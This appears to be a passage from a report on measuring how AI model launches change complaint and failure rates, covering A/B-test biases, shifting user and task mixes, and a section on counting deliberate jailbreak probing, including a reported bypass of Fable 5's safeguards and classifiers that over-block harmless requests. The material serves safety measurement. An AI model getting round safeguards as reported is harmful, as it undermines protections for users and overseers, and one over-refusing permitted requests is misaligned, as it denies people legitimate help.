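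Using only the last period is simpler, and it works when the periods differ by day of the week and the last one covers a full week. It can fail when the periods differ in which users enter. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) notes that frequent users tend to enter early. If everyone keeps the version they first received, the people who enter in the last period are mostly occasional users.

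The same post simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site. The new version works better for frequent users, but the old one works better for everyone else and overall. With 10% of visitors on the new version throughout, the experimenter correctly keeps the old one. When the share rises to 50% halfway through, the pooled totals favour the new version and the experimenter chooses wrongly. In this second case, frequent users make up a third of visitors on the new version and 57% of those on the old one, even though visitors were assigned at random at every moment.

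Some systems adjust the split automatically, sending more people to whichever version seems to be performing better. In simulations of the same site, this method usually picked the wrong version, and in 267 of 300 runs it also produced fewer conversions than an ordinary test. A fixed split is better for a developer who wants to explain complaints later.

### First impressions and heavy users

Results from a two-week test can be accurate for those two weeks but not for the months that follow. One reason is the *novelty effect*, which *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes as a stronger response to something because it is unfamiliar. This could make a new assistant look better or worse, since delighted users may overlook mistakes while curious ones may push the model until it fails. Habit can also affect early results, because people who learned to phrase requests for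 the old model may get poor answers from the new one until they adapt.

*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a way to detect novelty effects. The method calculates the daily difference between the arms and looks for a strong, consistent trend. It flagged many experiments, most of them run by people who had not expected a novelty effect. Big changes that users explore in the first days were among the most prone, and a new model is surely that sort of change. To estimate the effect's size, the study compares people who have used the new version many times with people who have barely used it. However, heavy users reach the experienced group first, so a careless comparison will confuse the effects of familiarity with differences between heavy users and everyone else. A test that starts on a weekend can also show a false trend.

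Heavy users distort short tests even without novelty. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test will catch about 150 of them, two-thirds of whom are heavy users. In general, someone who uses a product with probability $q$ on any given day appears in a test of $k$ days with probability

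$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

A one-week test would include nearly everyone in that example, but only about 21% of people who visit once a month on average. Where such light users are common, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

Wang and colleagues measured the bias in simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333. The usual estimate was too high by 0.022, or about 7%. Adding a novelty effect raised the error to 0.037. Their correction recalculates the result with each day left out in turn and uses the change to extrapolate to a much longer test. It cut the error to −0.002 without the novelty effect and 0.013 with it. They also report that the corrected estimates came closer to long-run results on several real data sets, but they give no figures.

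The bias affects averages per user, such as the mean number of complaints each user makes. The complaint rate per conversation is largely unaffected, because light users contribute few conversations in ordinary traffic too. But that rate is also biased if a trial closes once it has enough people, because heavy users will have filled most of the places.

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, by Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, lists lost cookies and survivorship bias among the problems of running a test for months. In a long holdback, the people who most want the new model may leave for a competitor, which would make those who remain on the old one seem unusually content.

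### Live trials at AI companies

The most detailed recent account is xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), which describes the "silent rollout" of a new model for its assistant Grok. From 1 to 14 November 2025, early versions of the model answered a growing share of real traffic on the web, on X and in mobile apps. Throughout, xAI ran blind comparisons between pairs of replies, and the new model won 64.78% of them against the old one.

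Paired comparisons handle the population problem well because both replies answer the same request, and they resist the ramp-up reversal because each comparison includes both models. But they measure which reply looks better, so a flattering or confidently wrong answer can win. The trial also covered several preliminary builds, so the 64.78% is an average over models that may have differed from the one released. The announcement does not report the number of comparisons, how the result varied over the two weeks, or any complaint rates, and it does not mention a holdback after the launch on 17 November.

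After its live trial failed to show that the April 2025 update was sycophantic, OpenAI planned to add an "alpha" phase to some releases for people who volunteer to give feedback. Volunteers are good at finding faults, but comparing them with everyone else brings back the population difference that randomisation removes. The rollout of the April update had expanded from the first users to all users in two days, which was too short to see a weekly cycle or a fading novelty effect.

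According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, Anthropic's response to the Claude Code faults includes gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. This limits the damage a bad change can do, but it allows a fair comparison only if the company chooses at random who gets the change first. Even then, complaint rates may not reveal a small drop in quality. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's tests had been too narrow to detect a 3% drop. If complaints rose by the same proportion, from 30 to 30.9 per 10,000 conversations, each group would need about six million conversations to detect the increase.

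### Model pickers, subscription tiers and newcomers

Many assistants let users choose a model from a menu, which breaks the assumption in most web experiments that people see only the version assigned to them. Grok 4.1, for example, launched both in a menu and in the product's automatic mode. The developer can still randomise the default model and compare users by the default they received, but the comparison quickly loses statistical power as more people override the default. If the default changes the model used in one conversation in ten, the difference between the groups shrinks about tenfold, and the test needs about a hundred times as many conversations to detect it.

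Access by subscription is not random. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to Business customers and to Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). The wider rollout of GPT-6 in October came with more visual responses (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*). Comparing September's Pro subscribers with free users would mostly show differences between the customers, and comparing free users before and after October would mix the effects of the model and the new feature. A developer could withhold the model from a few randomly chosen users in each tier, though people who pay $200 a month for the latest model may not accept this.

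A trial on existing users, like a replay of old conversations, leaves out people who come because of the launch. Suppose existing users make 20 complaints per 10,000 conversations with the old model and 18 with the new one. The launch then attracts newcomers who make 60 complaints per 10,000 conversations and account for a quarter of all conversations. The overall rate rises to 28.5, more than 40% above the old rate, even though existing users complain less with the new model.

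Extending the random assignment to newcomers helps only a little. Someone who signed up for an advertised model and received the old one has an extra reason to complain, which would inflate complaints about the old model. The developer also couldn't tell how much of the overall rise in complaints came from newcomers unless it recorded who arrived and what they asked for.

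## Recording which users and tasks arrived at launch

A developer can use a table to record who arrived. Each row covers one group of conversations, and the columns give the number of conversations and their share of the total before and after the launch. Further columns can hold complaints and graded failures. The developer can later use the shares as weights to adjust test results. Seven fields capture most of the ways a launch changes traffic.

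| Field | Where the value comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Sign-up date | A returning customer with a new account looks like a newcomer |
| Subscription tier | Billing records | People upgrade to get the new model, which hides their earlier tier |
| Product | Server logs | One coding session can generate hundreds of requests |
| Country | Billing or network address | Some users hide their location, and small countries can identify people |
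| Language | Automatic detection | Many messages mix languages or contain code |
| Task type | A language model's label | A different labelling model gives different labels |
| Conversation length | Number of turns | The new model can lengthen conversations by asking more questions |

Companies usually already record account age, tier, product, country and conversation length, so nobody has to look at what users wrote to get these. Software has to process the text to identify the language and task, but no person has to read it. Conversation length depends partly on the model's behaviour, so the length of the user's first message is a better guide to the request the user arrived with.

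Combining all seven fields at once produces too many groups to be useful. Four bands of account age, four tiers, three products, 20 countries, 10 languages, 10 tasks and three bands of length make 288,000 combinations, so a million conversations would average fewer than four in each. It is more practical to tabulate each field separately and combine only pairs likely to change together, such as account age and task.

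### Labelling tasks without reading conversations

Anthropic labels tasks with a tool called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers, and a model names each group. The software then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Analysts see only the names, summaries and sizes of the remaining groups. In a test on 19,476 invented transcripts with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough to do every day during a launch.

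Clio can reveal tasks that nobody thought to list. When an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, Anthropic looked for unforeseen risks by running Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the feature. But the minimum group sizes that protect privacy also remove rare tasks. For safety investigations, including the search for hostile users, Anthropic lifts those minimums and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

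Labelling errors distort the table even when they stay constant. Suppose a labeller recognises a fraction $s$ of coding conversations and wrongly gives the coding label to a fraction $q$ of the others. If coding's true share is $\pi$, the table will show

$$\hat{\pi} = s\pi + q(1-\pi)$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, a true rise from 20% to 30% appears as 24% to 31%, so the table understates the shift. If the errors change between the two periods, the table can show a shift that never happened. For example, if $q$ rises to 0.13 while coding stays at 20%, the table will show 26.4% instead of 24%. Anthropic switched its labelling model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two editions of its usage reports, and said that the effects of such changes tend to be modest. As with graders, a team can avoid these effects by using the same model for both periods.

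*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked a classifier that labelled conversations by the user's intent and found that only 35% of those labelled "expressing" belonged in that category. Coding labels are easier to check because coding also leaves logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared labels with automatic logs from Claude Code and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

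A labeller that works on public conversations may not work as well on a product's own traffic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside researchers tested their labelling questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. WildChat's users are also unusual. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that self-expression makes up 41% of non-work conversations in WildChat's Australian portion, compared with 11% in OpenAI's worldwide figures, though some of that gap may come from comparing one country with the world.

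### Who and what changed on Claude.ai

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, contains a public before-and-after comparison. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, from 13 to 20 November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled another million from 5 to 12 February 2026, which coincided with the release of Opus 4.6. Anyone comparing complaints from those two weeks would have to allow for the following changes.

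| Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | about 46% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Ten commonest tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Schooling needed to understand the user's messages | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |
| Average US hourly wage for the tasks | $49.3 | $47.9 |

(The February figure for work is what remains after subtracting personal use and coursework.)

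Anthropic gives several causes. Students in some countries were on winter break, and a rise in sign-ups from around February brought more casual users. Coding work was also moving to the API, which lets software send requests directly to a model.

The holidays can explain only part of the rise in personal use. If the drop in coursework had been the only change, personal use would have risen to 38% and work to 50%. Instead, personal use reached 42% and work stayed at about 46%. The table needs counts as well as shares because a group's share can grow when other traffic falls, even if its own traffic doesn't grow.

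New sign-ups probably explain little of the remaining rise. In February, personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among people who had joined a year earlier. If a fifth of all conversations had shifted from year-old accounts to brand-new ones, personal use would have risen by 1.2 percentage points. The rest of the rise may have come from work moving to the API, or from existing users changing what they asked for.

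The move of coding tasks to the API is hard to see between these two samples. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February, while the January edition gives both 34% and 36% for November. Anthropic reports that since August 2025 these tasks' share had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API, so much of the shift may have happened before November. Claude Code also splits one job into many small API requests, so a coding task that moves to the API can count many times.

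Both samples ran from Thursday to Thursday and included one weekend. Matching the days matters a great deal. In more detailed data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A team that compared the weekdays before a launch with the weekend after it would see a change twice as large as the one between November and February. Use also changes around particular dates. In the United States, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

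The model itself may cause some changes in the task mix. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. If newer models write code with fewer bugs, people need less debugging, and an analyst who attributes the shift entirely to changed demand will miss that improvement.

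### Longer-run changes on ChatGPT

ChatGPT's traffic has shifted towards personal use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automatic labels to study its consumer service from November 2022 to July 2025, and found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, reports that these messages multiplied about eightfold between June 2024 and July 2025, while work messages more than tripled. Complaints about work could therefore have tripled without any change in the failure rate. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share kept falling through December 2025.

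The users changed as well. Chatterji and colleagues found that early adopters were disproportionately male, that the gap between men and women later narrowed sharply, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. A test suite written only in English would therefore leave out most active users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

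Traffic can also change when no new users arrive. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't fall, but the growth in messages is a real change in behaviour. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved to more sensitive subjects, such as health and mental health. A before-and-after table should therefore separate accounts that were active in both periods from those that appear only after the launch.

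New features can change what people use a product for within months. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), which summarises the Chatterji study, reports that messages about images and other media grew from 2% to over 7% of ChatGPT's traffic in the year to July 2025, after the release of a new image generator. OpenAI reported a share of 7.8% after it released another image generator in April 2026.

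The study also rated interactions as good or bad automatically, and Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* gives the results by subject. There were 1.7 good interactions for every bad one in multimedia, 2.7 in technical help, more than 7 in self-expression and more than 4 overall. Among rated interactions, about 37% of those in multimedia were bad, compared with less than 20% overall. At those rates, a five-point rise in multimedia's share of interactions would add nearly one percentage point to the overall share of bad ones. The overall ratio of good to bad interactions nevertheless improved from about 3 in late 2024 to more than 4 in July 2025.

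Outsiders can build a rough version of the table for ChatGPT from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which includes breakdowns by country, age group, subject and work use up to September 2026. The data leave out business accounts and Codex, and because the totals are monthly, they don't show the first days after a launch separately.

### Why newcomers change the success rate

Anthropic's March edition gives an idea of how much newcomers can lower a quality measure. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The measure was Claude's own judgment of whether a conversation had succeeded, which may differ from the user's. In simplified form, the analysis fits the equation

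$$\text{success}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{tenure}_i + \gamma_{\text{task}(i)} + \delta_{\text{other}(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{tenure}_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ comes from a long-standing user and 0 otherwise. $\gamma$ gives each narrow task its own success rate, $\delta$ does the same for features such as the model, the user's country and the type of use, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. The number of interest is $\beta$, the remaining difference between long-standing and newer users.

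| What the comparison holds constant | Lead of long-standing users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 percentage points |
| The task | about 3 points |
| The task, model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

The 5-point gap is the relevant one for an overall success rate because newcomers bring their own tasks. If newer users' share of conversations rises by 20 percentage points after a launch, overall success falls by one point even though neither group's rate has changed. Starting from the 67% success rate that Anthropic reported for Claude.ai in November, unsuccessful conversations would rise from 33% to 34% of the total, a relative increase of about 3%.

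Newer users succeed less often, even though they have more personal conversations. Task labels alone could have suggested the opposite, because in November Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of conversations about managing everyday life and 61% of those about software development.

The data can't show why long-standing users succeed more often. People may learn to write better requests, or early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. People who got poor results may also have left, which could raise the average even if no one improved. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who join at the same time and use Claude equally often, half succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, for an average of 60%. If half of the less successful users leave within six months, the average among those who remain is 63.3%.

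These explanations still apply when users do the same task, because skilled users and those who stayed can differ from newcomers. In a single week of data, account age determines sign-up date, so a developer can't distinguish learning from differences between people who signed up at different times. To separate them, the developer would have to follow people from sign-up, including those who leave, and account for model changes along the way.

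If newcomers learn with experience, their failure rate should fall after launch. If they differ from early adopters in lasting ways, it should stay high. The rate will also fall if dissatisfied people leave, and a team that looks only at the rate may mistake this for an improvement.

Anthropic's Claude Code study found a larger gap between users with different levels of skill at the task. When a classifier rated the user a novice, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, meaning there was firm evidence such as passing tests. The figure was 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. These rates compare similar work in the same month. But the classifier inferred skill from the transcript of the same session, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look less skilled, which would exaggerate the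 gap.

### Stronger models get harder tasks

When users can choose between models, they tend to use stronger ones for harder work. Among paid Claude.ai accounts in February, 51% of usage went to Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model. Opus was used for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that a task pays in the labour market, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points in the API, where customers pay more for each request to a stronger model.

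The choice of product adds to the difference. In Anthropic's spring data, Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. (The 51% in February covered paid accounts only, so these figures don't show that people abandoned Opus.)

Suppose two models are equally good, each failing in 10% of coding conversations and 2% of everyday ones. If coding makes up 40% of one model's traffic and 20% of the other's, their overall failure rates will be 5.2% and 3.6%. The model that people trust with more coding will appear to fail about 44% more often.

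Recording the task does not fully correct for this, because users have reason to send the hardest jobs under each label to Opus. Anthropic's November data include Claude's estimate of how long a person would need to do each job without AI, and the success rate falls as that time rises. A developer could add bands of estimated time to the table if the same labelling model estimates the time for both models' traffic.

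Success rates are also hard to compare between products. By its own assessment, Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations but only 49% of API records. A Claude.ai conversation can contain several attempts and corrections, while each API record contains one request and one reply, so part of the 18-point gap may come from this difference. If a tenth of all traffic moved from Claude.ai to the API and both rates stayed the same, combined success would fall by 1.8 points.

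### Access in stages

In a staged launch, the user population changes at each stage. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations before Business and Pro customers received it in September.

Suppose the complaint rate for a new model is 5 per 10,000 conversations among organisations, 40 among paying subscribers and 12 among free users. At first only organisations have access, and they hold a million conversations a week. Subscribers then add three million a week, and free users later add 16 million. The overall complaint rate rises from 5 to 31 and then falls to 16, although the model and each group's rate stay the same. Anyone who began counting when subscribers gained access would conclude that the model had improved.

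To prevent this, the developer can record the date each account first gained access and keep each wave of users separate. People still waiting for the model can then serve as a rough comparison group. Suppose complaints among Pro subscribers rise from 40 to 46 per 10,000 after they get the model, while complaints among free users on the old one rise from 12 to 15 over the same weeks. The rise among Pro subscribers is larger by 3 per 10,000. Subtracting one rise from the other removes the effect of an outage that hit both groups equally. However, it assumes that the two groups' complaint rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when one group is excited about a new model and the other is annoyed at having to wait. People who bought a subscription to get the model need a separate row, because they were not Pro subscribers in the earlier period.

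Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company's API traffic had doubled within 48 hours of GPT-5's release. The increase could have come from new customers, existing customers sending more requests, or a few large software companies switching their products to the new model. OpenAI could tell these apart by counting each customer's requests before and after the release. It would still know little about the people using those customers' products, who may complain to the software company and never to OpenAI.

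## Counting deliberate probing separately

Records of account age, country and task don't show whether someone wants the model to fail. People who want it to fail can be a tiny share of users and still cause most of the failures, so a launch that attracts more of them can make an unchanged model look much worse.

### Who probes a new model

Many people probe models for fun. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Their jobs ranged from professor and security tester to artist and game designer. Most did it out of curiosity and enjoyment, and some also worried about the harm models could do. Public accounts of failures appeared within hours of each major company's launch, and a few enthusiasts compiled collections that others used, including the developers.

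Ordinary users also probe chatbots. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About 28% of those who answered the question had tried to get something the chatbot had refused to give them, and half of that group had tried only once. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives. One person was correcting a chatbot that had misread a harmless request.

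Only people who had met a refusal could have done this, and about two-thirds of them had done so. A new model that refuses more often may therefore lead to more probing. But the survey counts people who have ever tried, so it can't show what share of conversations are probes.

A smaller group wants help that the rules forbid. Anthropic (2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people abused its models, including for cyberattacks. Journalists look for failures worth a story, and companies invite some probing themselves. Anthropic opened a program for researchers to submit possible ways around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which it had launched in June 2026 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

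### How a small share moves the total

Suppose that ordinary conversations fail 0.1% of the time and probes fail 20% of the time. If probes make up a share $a$ of traffic, the overall failure rate is

$$F = (1-a)\times 0.1\% + a\times 20\%$$

When probes rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, the total rises from 0.30% to 0.70%, although the model has not changed.

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Ordinary use | Probes | Total |
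|---|---|---|---|
| Probes are 1% of traffic | 99 | 200 | 299 |
| Probes rise to 3% | 97 | 600 | 697 |
| Probes rise to 3%, but only 10% of them succeed | 97 | 300 | 397 |
| Probes fall to 0.5%, and ordinary failures double to 0.2% | 199 | 100 | 299 |

In the third row, the model resists probing twice as well as before, yet the total is a third higher than at the start. In the last row, the model has become twice as bad for ordinary users, but the total is the same as at the start.

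At the original failure rates, probes cause more than half of all failures once they exceed about 0.5% of traffic, because ordinary conversations rarely fail. If ordinary conversations failed 5% of the time, a rise in probing from 1% to 3% would barely change the overall failure rate.

### Hostile use in chat logs

No one has published the share of a commercial assistant's traffic that consists of probes. Several studies instead count *toxic* messages, which are those that software labels as abusive, threatening or sexual. This is a poor substitute, because it can include messages from angry customers and miss politely worded probes.

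For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Two detectors flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of user messages as toxic. At least one flagged 10.5%, but both flagged only 3.7%. By one detector's count, 89% of the toxic messages were sexual. The service didn't require an account, which probably attracted users who wanted to stay anonymous.

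Rates differ between products as well. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, about 3% to 4% of Perplexity conversations were toxic, compared with 11% to 13% of Grok conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections and labelled 5% of them as jailbreak attempts. But it based the label on toxicity alone, regardless of the user's intent, and two of the collections came from events held to attack models.

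The evidence on concentration is better. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts that people were copying from the internet. They found 9,845 uses from at most 1,297 of the 204,736 internet addresses in the data, or 0.6%. About half of these attempts drew a toxic reply. The seven prompts made up roughly 0.4% of user messages but produced about 3% of all toxic replies, about eight times their share of messages. That is still a small share of toxic replies, because toxic replies to other requests were also common on this service.

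Deliberate tests can account for most flagged conversations when the failure is rare. Anthropic searched about 133 million exchanges between its models and outside contractors for harmful biological content, after discovering that its usual filters had not been running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety tests accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Although contractors are not ordinary users, anyone who used the 1,197 flags to measure public danger would have been counting mostly the company's own tests.

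### Finding the probes

Repetition is one sign of probing. Someone who sends 20 slightly different versions of a refused request is probably trying to get past the refusal. However, people also repeat ordinary questions when an answer disappoints them, and businesses send thousands of near-identical requests through the API. Looking for repetition also misses anyone who tries only once. Searching for prompts that many accounts have copied gives fewer false alarms, but in WildChat such a search would have found the prompts behind only about 3% of toxic replies.

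Another approach is to look for accounts that produce an unusual number of failures or refusals. In *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of a social network of AI agents, ten accounts alone produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items. But 65% of what the most prolific of them posted was harmless, so labelling everything from that account as hostile would have been wrong most of the time. An account also isn't always one person, since a business account can send requests from thousands of customers and a determined prober can open several accounts.

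The number of banned accounts can't substitute for a count of deliberate probing. Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company bans accounts for many reasons, including use from countries it doesn't serve, so the eightfold rise doesn't mean that probing rose as much.

Classifiers, automated systems that label requests as dangerous, work on single conversations and can catch a first attempt. Their main weakness is that legitimate security work looks like an attack. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and a classifier often lacks this information. The company also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fortune (2026) quotes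 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Developers also adjust these classifiers after launch. Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic says a later change to its biology safeguards reduced the flagging of harmless biology requests. The flagged share of traffic would have changed both times even if users had kept asking the same things. Like graders and task labels, the classifier used to compare two periods should stay fixed, so it has to be separate from the one that blocks requests.

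Even a frozen classifier leaves some of the problem in place. Suppose it catches 80% of probes and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary conversations. With the failure rates from the earlier example, and an unchanged model, the team would see this:

| | Probes are 1% of traffic | Probes are 3% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations flagged | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Failure rate among flagged conversations | 5.8% | 11.1% |
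| Failure rate among the rest | 0.14% | 0.22% |

Both groups seem to have got worse. The flagged group now contains a larger proportion of real probes, and more missed probes have ended up among the rest. With $s$ for the 80% of probes caught and $q$ for the 2% of ordinary conversations wrongly flagged, the team can turn round the earlier formula for labelling errors and recover the true share of probes from the flagged share $\hat{a}$:

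$$a = \frac{\hat{a} - q}{s - q}$$

When $q$ is 2%, a flagged share of 2.78% gives the correct answer of 1%. If the team believes that $q$ is 2.5%, the same calculation gives less than 0.4%. Reviewers therefore need to check a large random sample of ordinary conversations to measure $q$ accurately.

All three methods should use only what the user wrote, preferably before the model's first reply. If a team labels conversations as probes because the model misbehaved in them, it will count some ordinary failures as probing and underestimate the ordinary failure rate. A team also can't identify probes by how elaborate they are. Creo and colleagues compared toxic and normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, and found almost no difference.

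### Why probing needs its own rate

Some probes expose faults that matter, so they should not simply be deleted from the data. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within hours it was producing explicit and harmful content. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, observe that one can blame either internet trolls or an evaluation that ignored how users would change the model's behaviour. Deleting the trolls' conversations would have removed the evidence for both explanations.

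Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a recent example. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. A safety figure that excluded deliberate probing would have omitted the bypass that led to this suspension. The model returned on 1 July with the new cybersecurity classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time.

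Deleting probes also lets a team under pressure excuse an embarrassing failure by deciding afterwards that it was only a probe. It is safer to publish the share of traffic that is probing, the failure rate among probes and the failure rate in ordinary use. The ordinary figures should include refusals of harmless requests, because a change like the one to Fable 5 may make the model better at resisting probes while giving programmers more reason to complain.

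The team should also decide before launch what counts as a successful probe. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that persuading the model to continue after a refusal did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. The grading method matters just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0% under one grading method and 2.7% under another.

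Probing rates are less precise than the number of conversations suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. For related prompts, a common approximation of the effective sample size is the number of observations divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of observations per cluster and $\rho$ measures how similar results within a cluster are. If 120 people each hold 25 probing conversations and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective sample size for the 3,000 conversations is about 880. One persistent person can noticeably shift the rate, so the report should also give the number of accounts.

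### Probers adapt to the model

Reweighting works poorly for probes because it assumes that a group fails at the same rate in the test as in live traffic. Probers, unlike people with coding questions, rewrite their prompts to make the model fail. They drop prompts that no longer work, try others and share the ones that succeed.

Suppose a developer replays old probes, which succeeded 20% of the time against the old model, and finds that only 5% succeed against the new one. If the developer correctly predicts that probes will be 3% of traffic, reweighting gives an overall failure rate of 0.25%. After launch, people find the new model's own weak points, and probes again succeed 20% of the time. The actual overall failure rate is then 0.70%, nearly three times the forecast.

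Public logs show less adaptation than this example assumes. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same over time, while the toxicity of replies fell in June 2023. They measured messages and replies separately, so they could rule out a drop in hostile messages as the cause. Both they and Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to an update of OpenAI's models. But a prober who switched to a different request that was just as toxic and complex would not have changed these measures, and the data end in spring 2024.

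Old probes are still useful for checking that known faults have not returned. To compare two models more fairly, a developer could give separate groups of testers equal time with each model and count how many groups succeed. The result would show how well the models resist that much effort, though the public may put in far more.

### Public test sets and ordinary traffic

Kaur measured how far two widely used public sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in two ways. The first scored similarity by the words two texts share, giving more weight to rare words. The second used a language model to compare the texts' meanings.

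| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial prompts with ordinary queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either method, the test prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary queries. A failure rate on these sets is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate for most users. This fits the mixed record of hard prompts in forecasts by Williams and colleagues, although those prompts came from real conversations.

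Prompts written to imitate attackers should look unlike ordinary questions, so Kaur warns that this difference does not show how far the test sets are from real attacks. If a model passed all 520 AdvBench prompts, and the prompts count as independent, its failure rate on prompts of that kind would be below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Without evidence linking the set to live traffic, the same result puts no upper limit on how often real probes succeed. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could supply this evidence, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

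## Allowing for who chooses to complain

A failure leads to a complaint only if the user notices it, knows where to report it and thinks a report is worth the trouble. Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations, so there are 100 failures in 10,000 conversations. If users report 5% of them, the developer receives 5 complaints. If a launch makes users more alert and they report 15%, the developer receives 15, three times as many, even though the model's failure rate hasn't changed.

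Leaving aside complaints made where nothing failed, the change in the complaint rate is the product of two other changes:

$$\frac{C_{new}}{C_{old}} = \frac{f_{new}}{f_{old}} \times \frac{r_{new}}{r_{old}}$$

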